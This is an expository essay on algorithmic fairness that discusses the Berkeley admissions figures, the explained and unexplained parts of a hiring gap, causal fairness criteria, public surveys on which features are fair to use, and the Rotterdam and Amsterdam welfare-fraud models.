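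Hertweck and colleagues argue against the "only if" with a case about rescue drones after a flood. Most orange people live in the dense city and most green people in the suburbs. A drone saves more lives in the city, so a model that maximises the number of rescues makes an orange person perhaps ten times as likely to survive as a green person. Hertweck and colleagues stipulate that this segregation arose from a mild, innate preference in both groups for living near people like themselves, not from injustice. They argue that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so the model should give the groups more equal chances even though no injustice or measurement bias needs correcting.

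This example is weaker, as Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge. Sending drones to the suburbs means more people drown, and they recommend a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved. The example makes it plausible that equal prospects have some moral weight even without past injustice, but it doesn't show that the rates must be exactly equal.

Lending differs from both examples. The disease test is perfect and helps everyone it sorts, while the lender's model is often wrong about people like Ruth and rejects them mainly to protect the lender. Flood victims all have the same urgent need, but applicants don't all have an equal claim to a loan, because some can't repay it. Past injustice is therefore a reason to examine the lender's approval rates, but it doesn't by itself justify requiring equal ones. The judgment also depends on how approval and rejection affect people.

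Equal approval rates may not help Ruth. The lender could achieve them by rejecting more white applicants, or by approving richer Black applicants from other postcodes. Lippert-Rasmussen raises both problems in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*. He argues that strict equality may call for making some people worse off without benefiting anyone, and that distributive justice concerns individuals, so group averages can hide how the people who matter fare.

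### The facts a moral verdict needs

In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) concludes that no single account is likely to explain all wrongful discrimination, and that the leading accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations face particular problems when applied to algorithms. Someone judging the postcode penalty should therefore collect the facts that matter to several accounts before choosing among them.

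Anyone judging whether a lender's model is wrong to penalise applicants for their postcode needs to know why the postcode predicts default and why it correlates with race. Hellman recommends a similar inquiry for classifications by sex in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*. She thinks courts should presume such a classification unlawful if past injustice probably explains why sex predicts the trait of interest. Even without certainty, a lender has some reason to avoid the penalty if the best available evidence suggests that it would compound an injustice, and stronger evidence makes that reason stronger. Housing records, wage data and the dates of local factory closures could all help. If the penalty almost disappears once the model includes household wealth, the history of that wealth matters too.

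Establishing the social meaning of the penalty requires a different kind of evidence. An investigator could compare the marked-down postcodes with the areas that earlier lenders refused to serve, and ask residents and other local people what they take such a refusal to mean. It also matters whether the managers knew about this history and what they did when they learned of the penalty.

The lender can see which approved borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it can't normally tell who its errors harm. To find out, it could approve a random sample of borderline applicants and track whether they repay, if this wouldn't expose them to serious harm. It should also record how much a mistaken rejection harms the applicant, how much a default harms both the borrower and the lender, and how badly off each of them was to begin with.

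The applicant's control over the feature also matters. Ruth can change her payment habits more easily than her address, which gives the lender a better reason to consider her payments. But it isn't always fair to penalise a trait just because someone could change it. People can change their religion, for example, but lenders shouldn't expect them to. The investigator should find out what Ruth would have to spend or give up to move, and whether her low income or earlier discrimination limits where she can go.

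Finally, the lender should compare the penalty with its alternatives, which a legal proportionality test may also require. It could retrain the model without postcodes, add records of rent and utility payments, or offer Ruth a smaller loan. Hellman warns that replacements can carry the same injustice, since discrimination also affects whether people can pay their rent and bills on time. The lender should therefore measure how each option changes defaults and who gets approved. If rent records predict default almost as well and allow more applicants like Ruth to qualify, the case for the penalty is weak. If every alternative leads to many more defaults, someone has to decide how to divide the burden among the lender's owners, its other borrowers and Ruth.

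## Separating the justified part of a group difference from the rest

A difference between groups often has several causes, and people may object to only some of them. If a firm hires more men than women, part of the gap may come from prejudice and part from the jobs that men and women apply for. An auditor who wants to report only the objectionable part needs an *explanatory variable*, which is one that somebody has accepted as a legitimate reason for a difference between groups. Given such a variable, separating the objectionable part of the gap from the rest is mostly arithmetic.

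### The Berkeley admissions figures

The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. At equal admission rates, it would have admitted about 277 more women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) looked for the departments responsible for the gap.

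Each department's faculty made most of the admissions decisions. Of the 85 departments that allowed a comparison, only four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, 26 fewer in total. Six other departments had admitted 64 fewer men than expected in total.

The gap came mainly from where people applied. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to reject a larger share of their applicants. Bickel and colleagues compare this to a net with two sizes of mesh. If all the fish are the same size, but the females swim at the small mesh and the males at the large one, only males get through, even though a fish's sex doesn't affect whether it fits through either mesh.

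To correct for this, they multiplied the number of women who applied to each department by that department's overall admission rate, then added up the results to get an expected total of about 1,433 women admitted. Berkeley had admitted 60 more than that, 1,493. Statisticians call it *Simpson's paradox* when a pattern in the total disappears or reverses within the groups that make up the total.

The correction assumes that the men and women who applied to a given department were equally well qualified, which Bickel and colleagues did not test. If the women were better qualified, equal admission rates could conceal discrimination against them. A campus-wide total can also hide biases that cancel out. If one department admitted 50 too few women and another admitted 50 too many, the total would show no bias. Checking departments separately avoids that problem but requires 85 comparisons. The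 result in the department that looked worst for women would arise by chance only 69 times in 100,000 if that department were the only one tested, but the chance of finding at least one result that extreme among 85 departments was about 57 in 1,000.

Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, but thought that women had been "shunted by their socialization and education" into fields that were more crowded, less well funded, and often led to worse jobs. Many women had studied too little mathematics to apply to the departments that were easier to enter. Women's choice of department is therefore a good defense of the committees, but not of the schools that had prepared them.

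### A hiring gap across two tracks

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm that has two job tracks, A and B.

| | Men applying | Men hired | Women applying | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track A | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Track B | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 12 (15%) |
| Both | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 22 (22%) |

The total gap is 30 percentage points. Women do worse than men within each track, so the choice of track cannot account for all of it.

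Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, give a formula for the part it does account for. They begin by estimating the rate at which the firm would have hired in each track if it had treated men and women alike. For this they take the plain average of the two existing rates:

P\*(hired | track) = [P(hired | track, man) + P(hired | track, woman)] / 2

The result is 55% for track A and 17.5% for track B. The explained difference is the gap that would remain if everyone faced these rates but still applied to the same tracks as before:

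D(explained) = Σ [P(track | man) − P(track | woman)] × P\*(hired | track)

= (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.55 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.175

= 0.33 − 0.105 = 0.225

The choice of track therefore explains 22.5 of the 30 points. The other 7.5 are what Žliobaitė and colleagues call "bad discrimination".

The method can also detect discrimination against a group that has the higher overall hiring rate. Suppose the women had made 80 applications to A and 20 to B, the men had done the reverse, and the hiring rates for women and men within each track had stayed the same. The firm would then have hired 43 women and 28 men. The women's overall hiring rate would be 15 points higher than the men's, but it would still be lower within each track, and the formula would still give an unexplained difference of 7.5 points against them.

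Žliobaitė and colleagues admit that there is "no unique way" to work out the correct rates. Other choices divide the same 30 points differently:

| Rates treated as correct | Track A | Track B | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's rates | 60% | 20% | 24 points | 6 points |
| Women's rates | 50% | 15% | 21 points | 9 points |
| Plain average | 55% | 17.5% | 22.5 points | 7.5 points |
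| All applicants pooled | 58% | 16% | 25.2 points | 4.8 points |

With the men's rates, the unexplained part is the number of extra women the firm would have hired if it had treated women as it treated men. With the women's rates, it is the number of men the firm would not have hired if it had treated men as it treated women. Using the plain average of the two rates makes sense if the firm's bias helped about as many men as it hurt women. Žliobaitė and colleagues assume this because they picture a decision-maker who scores everyone fairly, then adds a fixed bonus for men and subtracts the same amount for women. Such a bias changes the outcome only for people near the cut-off.

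Žliobaitė and colleagues give a good reason not to pool all the applicants, even though pooling may look like the most neutral choice. Most applicants to track B are women, so the firm's penalty against women lowers B's pooled rate, and some of the discrimination is then counted as the track's ordinary selectivity. A firm that wanted to look good could pool the rates and report 4.8 points, while its critics could use the women's rates and report 9. An auditor should give the range and say which rates produced each figure.

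### Choosing what counts as an explanation

The formula will return a number for any variable put in place of the track. Žliobaitė and colleagues tried this with Adult, a widely used dataset of people's incomes. On average, the women in it earned much less than the men and worked 36.4 hours a week, compared with 42.4 for the men. Working hours explained some of the income gap. A variable for family relationship explained far more, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife", so it largely repeats the person's sex.

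A statistical test would not catch the problem, because "wife" correlates with both sex and income, as an explanatory variable should. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore require the law or an expert in the field to choose the explanatory variable, and they leave lawyers to decide whether "husband" and "wife" qualify. Yeom and colleagues' test for proxy use also depends on someone declaring a variable acceptable.

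Even when a variable plausibly explains a group difference, treating the difference as justified needs an argument. *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013) considers an employer who selects by level of education and hires more men because more of the male candidates are highly educated. The paper describes that difference as neither undesirable nor illegal. This conclusion is premature, since the employer in *Griggs v. Duke Power* also selected by education and lost. Education will explain a difference in any firm that selects by it, but it justifies the difference only if the job requires it.

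A good explanation for a group difference can also go out of date. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes an admissions system that St George's Hospital Medical School in London built from the records of earlier reviewers, who had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. Non-native speakers of English made more of these mistakes, so the system came to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection. Poor English might once have explained part of the gap in rejection rates, but it stopped doing so when non-native applicants' English improved. The system could still reject an excellent candidate because of her birthplace or address.

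In the two-track firm, the most important question is why so many women applied to B. If they simply preferred the work, an auditor could reasonably accept the track as an explanation and report 7.5 points of unwanted bias.

Now suppose that the firm's recruiters told women that B would suit them better, and that without this advice 80 of the 100 women would have applied to A, as the men did. If the firm had also hired women at the men's rates, it would have hired 52 women, the same number as men. All 30 points then come from treating women differently, and if the steering was unjust, all 30 are unwanted. If instead only 50 women would have applied to A without the advice, differences in preference explain (0.8 − 0.5) × (0.55 − 0.175), or 11.25 points, and the other 18.75 are unwanted.

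The hiring data can't show which of these stories is true, because all of them produce the same figures. An investigator would have to look at what happened before anyone applied, such as which advertisements women saw, what recruiters wrote to them, and which track they asked about first. Žliobaitė and colleagues rule out steering by assuming that any discrimination in the past records came directly from decisions based on sex, with none hidden in the explanatory variable.

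Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) make the point more generally in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. A model can pass a fairness test on the people it assesses even if the way they came to be assessed was unfair. They mention lenders who discriminate before anyone applies.

The tracks' hiring rates need checking too, since the track accounts for 22.5 points only because the firm hires a much smaller share of applicants to B than to A. If the firm created few places in B because it undervalued work that women usually do, that would be a reason to reject the explanation even if every woman chose B freely.

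### Comparing people within a track

Under *conditional parity*, a model must select men and women at the same rate once they have the same value of the explanatory variable:

P(hired | track, man) = P(hired | track, woman), for every track

This rule compares decisions, unlike conditional estimation parity, which compares prediction errors. The two-track firm breaks the rule because it hires 60% of men and 50% of women in A, and 20% of men and 15% of women in B.

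If the firm hired everyone at the pooled rates of 58% in A and 16% in B, men and women in the same track would have equal chances, but the rate for B would still be low partly because the firm used to mark women down. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore want the rates to be correct as well as equal, and would set them at 55% in A and 17.5% in B. Neither set of rates helps women whom the recruiters steered into B.

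### Drawing the gap as a causal graph

Steering is a claim about causes, and conditional parity takes no account of causes. Some researchers therefore start from a graph in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The simplest graph of the two-track firm has two causal paths from sex to hiring:

- Sex → Hired
- Sex → Track → Hired

The direct path covers any difference in how the firm treats men and women who apply to the same track. The other path covers the effect of sex on which track people apply to.

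*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness*, rules out both. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let S be the person's sex, X the other recorded facts, U the background factors that nothing else in the graph affects, and Ŷ the model's output. The condition is:

P(Ŷ with S set to s | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ with S set to s′ | X = x, S = s)

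Both sides describe the same person, with the same background factors U. Suppose Ana applied to track B. The investigator first infers her likely background factors, such as her talents, from her record. The investigator then changes her sex in the causal model, updates everything that sex affects, including her choice of track, and recalculates her chance of being hired. As a man, Ana would probably have applied to track A, where the chances are better. By this standard, a model that hires by track therefore treats her unfairly, even if it treats men and women within each track identically, and the whole 30-point gap counts as unfair.

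The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only information that the protected attribute does not affect. This differs from deleting the attribute, which Kusner and colleagues show can make matters worse. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race are also more likely to drive red cars, but for reasons unrelated to aggression, and they have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge them. Adding race to a simple linear model removes the problem, because the model can then separate the preference for red cars linked to aggression from the preference linked to race.

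Counterfactual fairness rests on the strong judgement that *no* effect of the protected attribute may influence the decision. Two other approaches allow exceptions. In 2017, Kilbertus and colleagues proposed that a person could name certain variables as *resolving variables*. The protected attribute affects a resolving variable in a way that the person accepts as non-discriminatory, so any path through that variable is acceptable. A resolving variable is the causal counterpart of an explanatory variable. If the auditor accepts the track as a resolving variable, only the direct path from sex to hiring remains objectionable.

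That is too blunt if some women preferred B and recruiters steered others there, because both causes act through the track. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, have the person label whole paths instead. A decision is fair under their rule if it would have been the same had the person's sex been different along the unfair paths only. With the reasons for choosing a track added, the graph has three paths:

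| Path | What an investigator can try to measure | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sex → Hired | How differently the firm treats men and women in the same track | Whether anything about the job justifies the difference |
| Sex → Interests → Track → Hired | How many women would choose B without any advice | Whether a preference shaped by upbringing is a fair reason for worse prospects |
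| Sex → Recruiters' advice → Track → Hired | How many women the advice moved into B | Whether the advice was unjust |

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write the rule in a form that makes the human contribution easy to find:

E[D(Π, s′) | W] = E[D | W]

D is the decision, W is the information used to decide which people to compare, and Π is the set of unfair paths. D(Π, s′) is the decision a person would receive if their sex were changed to s′ along the paths in Π and left unchanged along all others. Someone has to specify Π before the calculation begins, and neither the data nor the mathematics can show that it is wrong.

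Chiappa and Gillam write that the effect of gender on Berkeley admissions through the choice of department "is not unfair", but they give no argument for this. Bickel and colleagues, who had studied the admissions, thought that women's upbringing and schooling had pushed them towards crowded departments. Both groups could accept the same causal graph and the same numbers. Someone who holds the university responsible for correcting the effects of schooling would label the department path unfair, and a program using Chiappa and Gillam's method would then produce different decisions.

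Drawing a graph does not settle which rates are correct either. In causal work, the *direct effect* is the change in the outcome when sex changes along the direct path alone. Changing the women's sex to male while leaving them in the tracks they applied to raises hires from 22 to 28, a direct effect of 6 points. Changing the men's sex to female while leaving them in their tracks lowers hires from 52 to 43, a direct effect of 9 points. These effects equal the unexplained parts calculated earlier from the men's and women's rates, respectively.

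The figures are also valid only if no unmeasured factor affects both which track people apply to and whether they are hired. Suppose people with technical degrees are more likely to apply to A and more likely to be hired in either track. Then part of the apparent effect of the track is due to the degree. An investigator without records of people's degrees cannot separate the two effects by comparing hiring rates.

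### What causal fairness rules do to decisions

Enforcing the path labels can have strange results even when every label is correct. Nilforoshan and colleagues show this with an imaginary college where race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which in turn affect their test scores in two ways. Better opportunities improve academic preparation, which the college considers a fair influence on admission, and also raise scores directly, for example through test coaching, which it considers unfair. The admissions committee sees only each applicant's race and test score.

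Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that wanted both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group, then calculated the best admissions policy that each fairness rule would allow. Under both counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, the best policy was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance. Without either rule, the college could have admitted the same number of students, including more eventual graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

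The rule leads to a lottery because it requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance they would have had if their race had been different, taken over all the test scores they might then have had. Under any policy that obeys the rule, some applicant has the best chance. No chance in that applicant's average can be higher than their own, so the average can equal it only if every chance in it does. If any score was possible, everyone in the other group must therefore have the best chance. The averages for the remaining applicants then contain only that chance, so they must have it too.

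The same thing would happen to the two-track firm if it knew only applicants' sex and track and had to satisfy counterfactual fairness. It now hires 74 of its 200 applicants. To keep that total, it would have to ignore which job each person had applied for and give everyone a 37% chance. The number of women hired would rise from 22 to 37, but the firm would hire about 37 people for each track, regardless of how many it needed.

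This result holds only if the rule compares people using all the information the decision-maker has, and a change of race or sex could lead to any other possible record. If a change of race would alter every applicant's score by the same number of points, the college could comply by setting two cut-offs that far apart. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still could not use their test scores.

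Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a broader theorem. For any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, there is another feasible policy that every decision-maker they consider would prefer, and this is true in almost every possible population. These decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants within each group, and disagree only about how much diversity matters. The theorem also assumes that admitting one student does not affect how another fares, that the value of admitting applicants varies smoothly rather than bunching at a few levels, and that the rule compares people within a limited number of categories, at least two of which include members of every group. A similar result holds for some rules that require equal error rates, including non-causal versions.

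The theorem is a good reason not to impose a causal rule on a model without first checking whom the constrained model would admit or reject. It is a weaker objection to labelling paths, because it proves that a better policy exists but not how much better, and "better" means better by the decision-makers' own goals. Someone might think that counting an unfairly low score against an applicant wrongs her regardless of how many students graduate. That view is harder to hold in the simulated college, where the rule also leaves fewer places for the disadvantaged group.

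Nilforoshan and colleagues would prefer the college to state what it wants and choose the policy that achieves the most of it. In their example, the college gives each student from the disadvantaged group a bonus of λ, which is the value of diversity relative to an extra graduate. They set λ at 1/4 in the simulation. A real college would have to choose its own value, so it would need to judge how much each outcome is worth instead of which causal paths are justified.

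### Whether sex is a separate cause

All the causal rules treat sex or race as a variable with effects of its own. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020) that this misunderstands what these categories are. A causal graph is supposed to be modular, meaning that someone could change one causal link without changing the others. The graph of the two-track firm therefore presupposes that a person first has a sex, and that advice, interests and job tracks are separate, later effects that could have been different.

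Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. Being a woman in a particular society partly consists of facing certain expectations about work, family and behaviour. Similarly, moving diagonally is part of what makes a chess piece a bishop, so it would be odd to say that being a bishop causes the piece to move that way. Someone who imagines changing a person's sex but keeping the expectations, or removing the expectations but keeping the sex, is no longer imagining the same social category.

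Suppose everyone at the firm thinks of track B as women's work. An investigator who compares men and women within B finds that the firm hires 20% of the men and 15% of the women, and calls the difference the direct effect of sex. But applying to B is surprising for a man and expected for a woman, so managers may read the same application quite differently depending on the applicant's sex. Male and female applicants therefore differ in more than sex, even within the same track.

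On this view, researchers should stop trying to isolate the effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest diagrams that show what makes up the category of sex, so that people can debate which ways of acting on that category are wrong.

One reply from defenders of causal methods is to study what the decision-maker perceives, an approach Nilforoshan and colleagues credit to Greiner and Rubin (2011). An experimenter can change the name on a CV at a definite moment without changing anyone's sex or race. This works well for the direct path in the two-track firm, since the managers see an application with a name on it. It is less helpful for steering that began in childhood, because no single perception produced it. It also leaves open what a category such as race includes. A researcher who tries to separate what a name suggests about race from what it suggests about social status has assumed that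 status is not part of race, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would dispute.

Another approach is to break the category into parts. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow argued in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016) that researchers can treat race as a collection of elements, such as neighbourhood, dialect and skin colour, and study the effects of those that can change. The two-track firm could study the recruiters' advice by giving it to applicants at random. If women who didn't receive the advice applied to A far more often than women who did, the firm would have good evidence of steering without needing a theory of what sex is. But the experiment would measure only the effect of the advice, and someone would still have to decide which other elements to examine.

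A defender of the graph could also take "sex" to mean the sex recorded at birth, which comes before any choice of career. The arrows would then mean only that society, as it is now, would have treated the person differently if the birth certificate had recorded a different sex. That claim makes sense even if social expectations are part of what it is to be a woman. But it takes those expectations as given, so it cannot be used to predict whom the firm would hire in a society that had abandoned them.

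The objection is convincing against describing the 7.5 points as the effect of sex and the 22.5 points as the effect of something else. The figures are still useful, since women did fare worse than men within each track, and whether the recruiters' advice changed women's applications is still a factual question. But if the firm expects women to apply to B, the track is a doubtful justification for hiring fewer of them, because that expectation is itself a disadvantage of being a woman there.

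## Choosing who decides and recording the reasons

Someone has to decide whether a job track justifies a hiring gap or a postcode justifies a lower credit score, because data cannot settle these questions. Often the developer decides, by picking the inputs and the fairness measure before anyone else sees the model. *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026), a Dutch progress report on profiling by government, objects that officials often present profiling as a technical choice when they are deciding how the state should treat its citizens. It adds that there is often no explicit democratic debate about whether to profile people at all.

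### What each candidate knows

| Who might decide | What they know | What authority they have |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | How the model works and what removing a feature would cost | Only what their employer gives them, and they have a stake in the model's success |
| Domain experts, such as doctors or caseworkers | What a feature means in practice | Authority on facts, but not on whose interests should prevail |
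| Regulators and legislatures | The law and the competing claims on public money | Power to bind everyone, though mostly through general rules |
| Affected people | What a refusal or an investigation does to someone's life | A direct stake, though a few representatives may not speak for all |
| The general public | What most people find acceptable | Weight of numbers, though most of them will never face the decision |
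| Language models | How people have written about fairness | None, because nobody can hold a model responsible |

The people who know most about a model often have the least right to decide what is fair. A data scientist can calculate how much accuracy a credit model loses without postcodes, but was not elected to decide what that accuracy is worth. A legislature has the right to decide, but it seldom considers questions as specific as whether one missed appointment is a fair reason to investigate somebody. It therefore makes sense for developers and experts to supply the facts, for affected people to explain what is at stake, and for an official or elected body that has to answer for the result to make the decision.

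### Asking the public which features are fair

For an early survey, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues asked 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The survey described judges in Broward County, Florida, using a program to help decide whom to release on bail. The respondents were 196 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 380 people from a panel that roughly matched the US census.

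Respondents rated ten features from 1 to 7 for fairness. The Mechanical Turk workers answered as follows, leaving out neutral ratings:

| Feature | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
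| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

A majority thought half of the features were unfair, although none of them was race or sex. The census-matched panel ranked the features similarly but agreed less.

To find out why, the researchers also asked respondents to rate each feature on eight properties. Four were whether the feature was relevant, reliably measurable, private, and changeable by choice. The other four concerned cause and effect: whether the feature could lead someone to breach bail, whether using it could start a vicious cycle, whether using it could harm legally protected groups, and whether it could result from belonging to such a group.

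A simple statistical model used these eight ratings to predict whether a person would call a feature fair, with 88% accuracy for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the panel. Relevance mattered most, with each extra point on its scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" rating by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for whether the feature causes the outcome and 1.18 for whether people can choose it. The two properties about protected groups made no significant difference.

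Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people mostly share moral reasoning but disagree about the facts, especially about causes. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, respondents' agreement was below 0.2 on whether each feature harmed protected groups or resulted from membership of one. If the conclusion is right, better evidence could settle many disputes, but people may struggle to agree on the causal graph that the methods in the previous section start from.

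The first half of that conclusion is open to doubt, because calling a feature "relevant for making this decision" comes close to saying that the judge may use it. Someone who thinks school grades should not affect bail may call them irrelevant for that reason. The researchers found that asking about fairness hardly changed the overall pattern of property ratings, but each person's sense of fairness could still have shaped both their ratings and their fairness judgments.

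The same year, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned such opinions into a method for choosing a model's inputs. For each feature, 200 Mechanical Turk workers said whether it was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it led to more false alarms for one group than another. A set of features F then gets a score:

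process fairness(F) = |⋂ U(f)| / |U|, taken over every feature f in F

U is the set of people asked, and U(f) is the set of those who call feature f fair. Suppose 180 of 200 people call the number of past offences fair, 80 call age fair, and 75 call both fair. A model that uses both features scores 75/200, or 0.375. Adding a feature can never raise the score, because it can only give people another reason to object. Two other versions of the score use the answers to the second and third questions when a feature raises accuracy or widens the gap.

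The researchers trained a model on each of the 512 possible subsets of nine features about defendants, then looked for the most accurate one that kept the share of respondents objecting to at least one of its features under a chosen limit. Under a strict limit, the best model relied on past offences. At a limit of 55%, the best model left out some approved features, included age and was much more accurate. Whoever uses the method chooses the limit, so the survey results alone don't determine whether a court may use age.

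Models with high scores also had similar error rates for white and non-white people, both here and in data on New York police stops. The features that people approved of happened to correlate only weakly with race, which won't be true everywhere. The choice of respondents also affects the results, because very conservative workers accepted more features than very liberal ones, whose approval fell much further when a feature widened the gap between groups. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say they do not claim that Mechanical Turk workers are the right people to ask.

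Later work suggests that rating features one by one misses much of what people care about. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a qualitative study of a loan model, only four participants focused on which features would show whether someone could afford the loan, rather than on whether outcomes were fair to the groups they wanted to protect. *EARN Fairness* (2024) had participants choose and negotiate fairness measures. Some thought it fairest to compare individuals, some wanted to protect one characteristic, and others wanted to check combinations such as age and gender. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) calculates procedural fairness from feature attributions instead of public opinion. This is cheaper than a survey, but someone must specify the protected attribute first.

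Asking a language model what people think would be cheaper still, but *Fair Like Us?* (2026) suggests that it would be a poor substitute for a survey on something like personality, where people split almost evenly. The study compared models' judgements about dividing resources with people's, and found the closest match where people agreed with one another. Advanced reasoning models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, matched people less well than some smaller models did. In *Outraged AI* (2025), the models' answers expressed stronger negative emotion about unfair divisions than people's answers did. Neither study tested judgements about features.

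### When the majority approves of discrimination

Suppose a city asks 1,000 residents whether it may use nationality to select welfare applicants for investigation. If 900 approve, the feature scores 0.9, even if most of the 100 who object are foreign nationals. Prejudiced answers count as much as considered ones, and the people who would face the investigations are outvoted.

The 2018 respondents rated race and sex among the least fair features, so the surveys contain no example of this. But they lived in a country that had restricted race and sex discrimination by law for half a century, so we can infer little from their answers about groups with weaker legal protection. A city could exclude unlawful features before the vote, but people would still be voting on the proxies for them, which cause most of the disputes. The objection seems to rule out treating a majority as the final judge.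 A survey is still useful evidence that many people will distrust a system, or that its developers have overlooked a concern.

A committee of experts could decide instead. In 2023 the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit convened one to examine a model that Rotterdam had used from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. The committee's five members were two academics, an ombudsman, a researcher from another ombudsman's office and an alderman from Tilburg. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) gives their verdicts on 17 variables.

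The committee accepted six variables, including age, housing arrangements and missing an appointment. It rejected the other 11, among them postcode, sex, number of children, low literacy and "assertiveness". Missing an appointment was reasonably connected to whether someone was cooperating, whereas assertiveness depended on a caseworker's impression. Low literacy indicates a risk of mistakes on the form, but it is also a proxy for ethnic origin. The committee would have been more willing to allow it if the city had wanted to find people who needed help with their forms.

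Reasons like these are more useful than percentages because critics can respond to them. But expertise does not give a committee the right to decide, and Algorithm Audit says it has no mandate to make binding rulings. In Amsterdam, a council that included welfare recipients had called the use of age in a similar model discriminatory. The Rotterdam committee allowed age, noting that cities already exempt people over retirement age from re-examination. Both positions are reasonable, and expertise alone can't settle which should prevail. Rotterdam had already given experts a formal place in city government in 2022 through its Algoritmeadviesraad, a board of academics who specialise in urban algorithms, but this board also only advises.

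### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam consulted almost everyone on the list of candidates. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

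The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 features, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score.

The city's data-protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other citizens, opposed it. After hearing about the plan in late 2021, its members objected to variables such as year of birth, and the developers removed age and some others. In March 2022 the council still told the city to stop, arguing that processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were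 fraudulent. The city went ahead despite this objection, which removing variables could not resolve.

City officials also had to choose what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data, published these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
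| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures make the model look biased against non-Dutch applicants, and the last makes it look biased against Dutch ones. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it thought the last gave too much weight to efficiency. These reasons are good but political. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, complained that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

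To correct the first version, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western nationals whose cases had warranted investigation and to non-Western nationals whose cases had not, and less weight to the other two groups. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared in tests, but the pattern changed again when the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

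| Who or what did the screening | Groups it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model | Non-Dutch nationals, non-Western nationals (almost twice as often as Western ones) and men |
| Corrected model, in tests | Men and parents, with nationalities about equal |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals, women (22% more often than men) and parents |

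The developers had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew as a result. Lighthouse Reports also found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved one. This was partly because more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the new bias.

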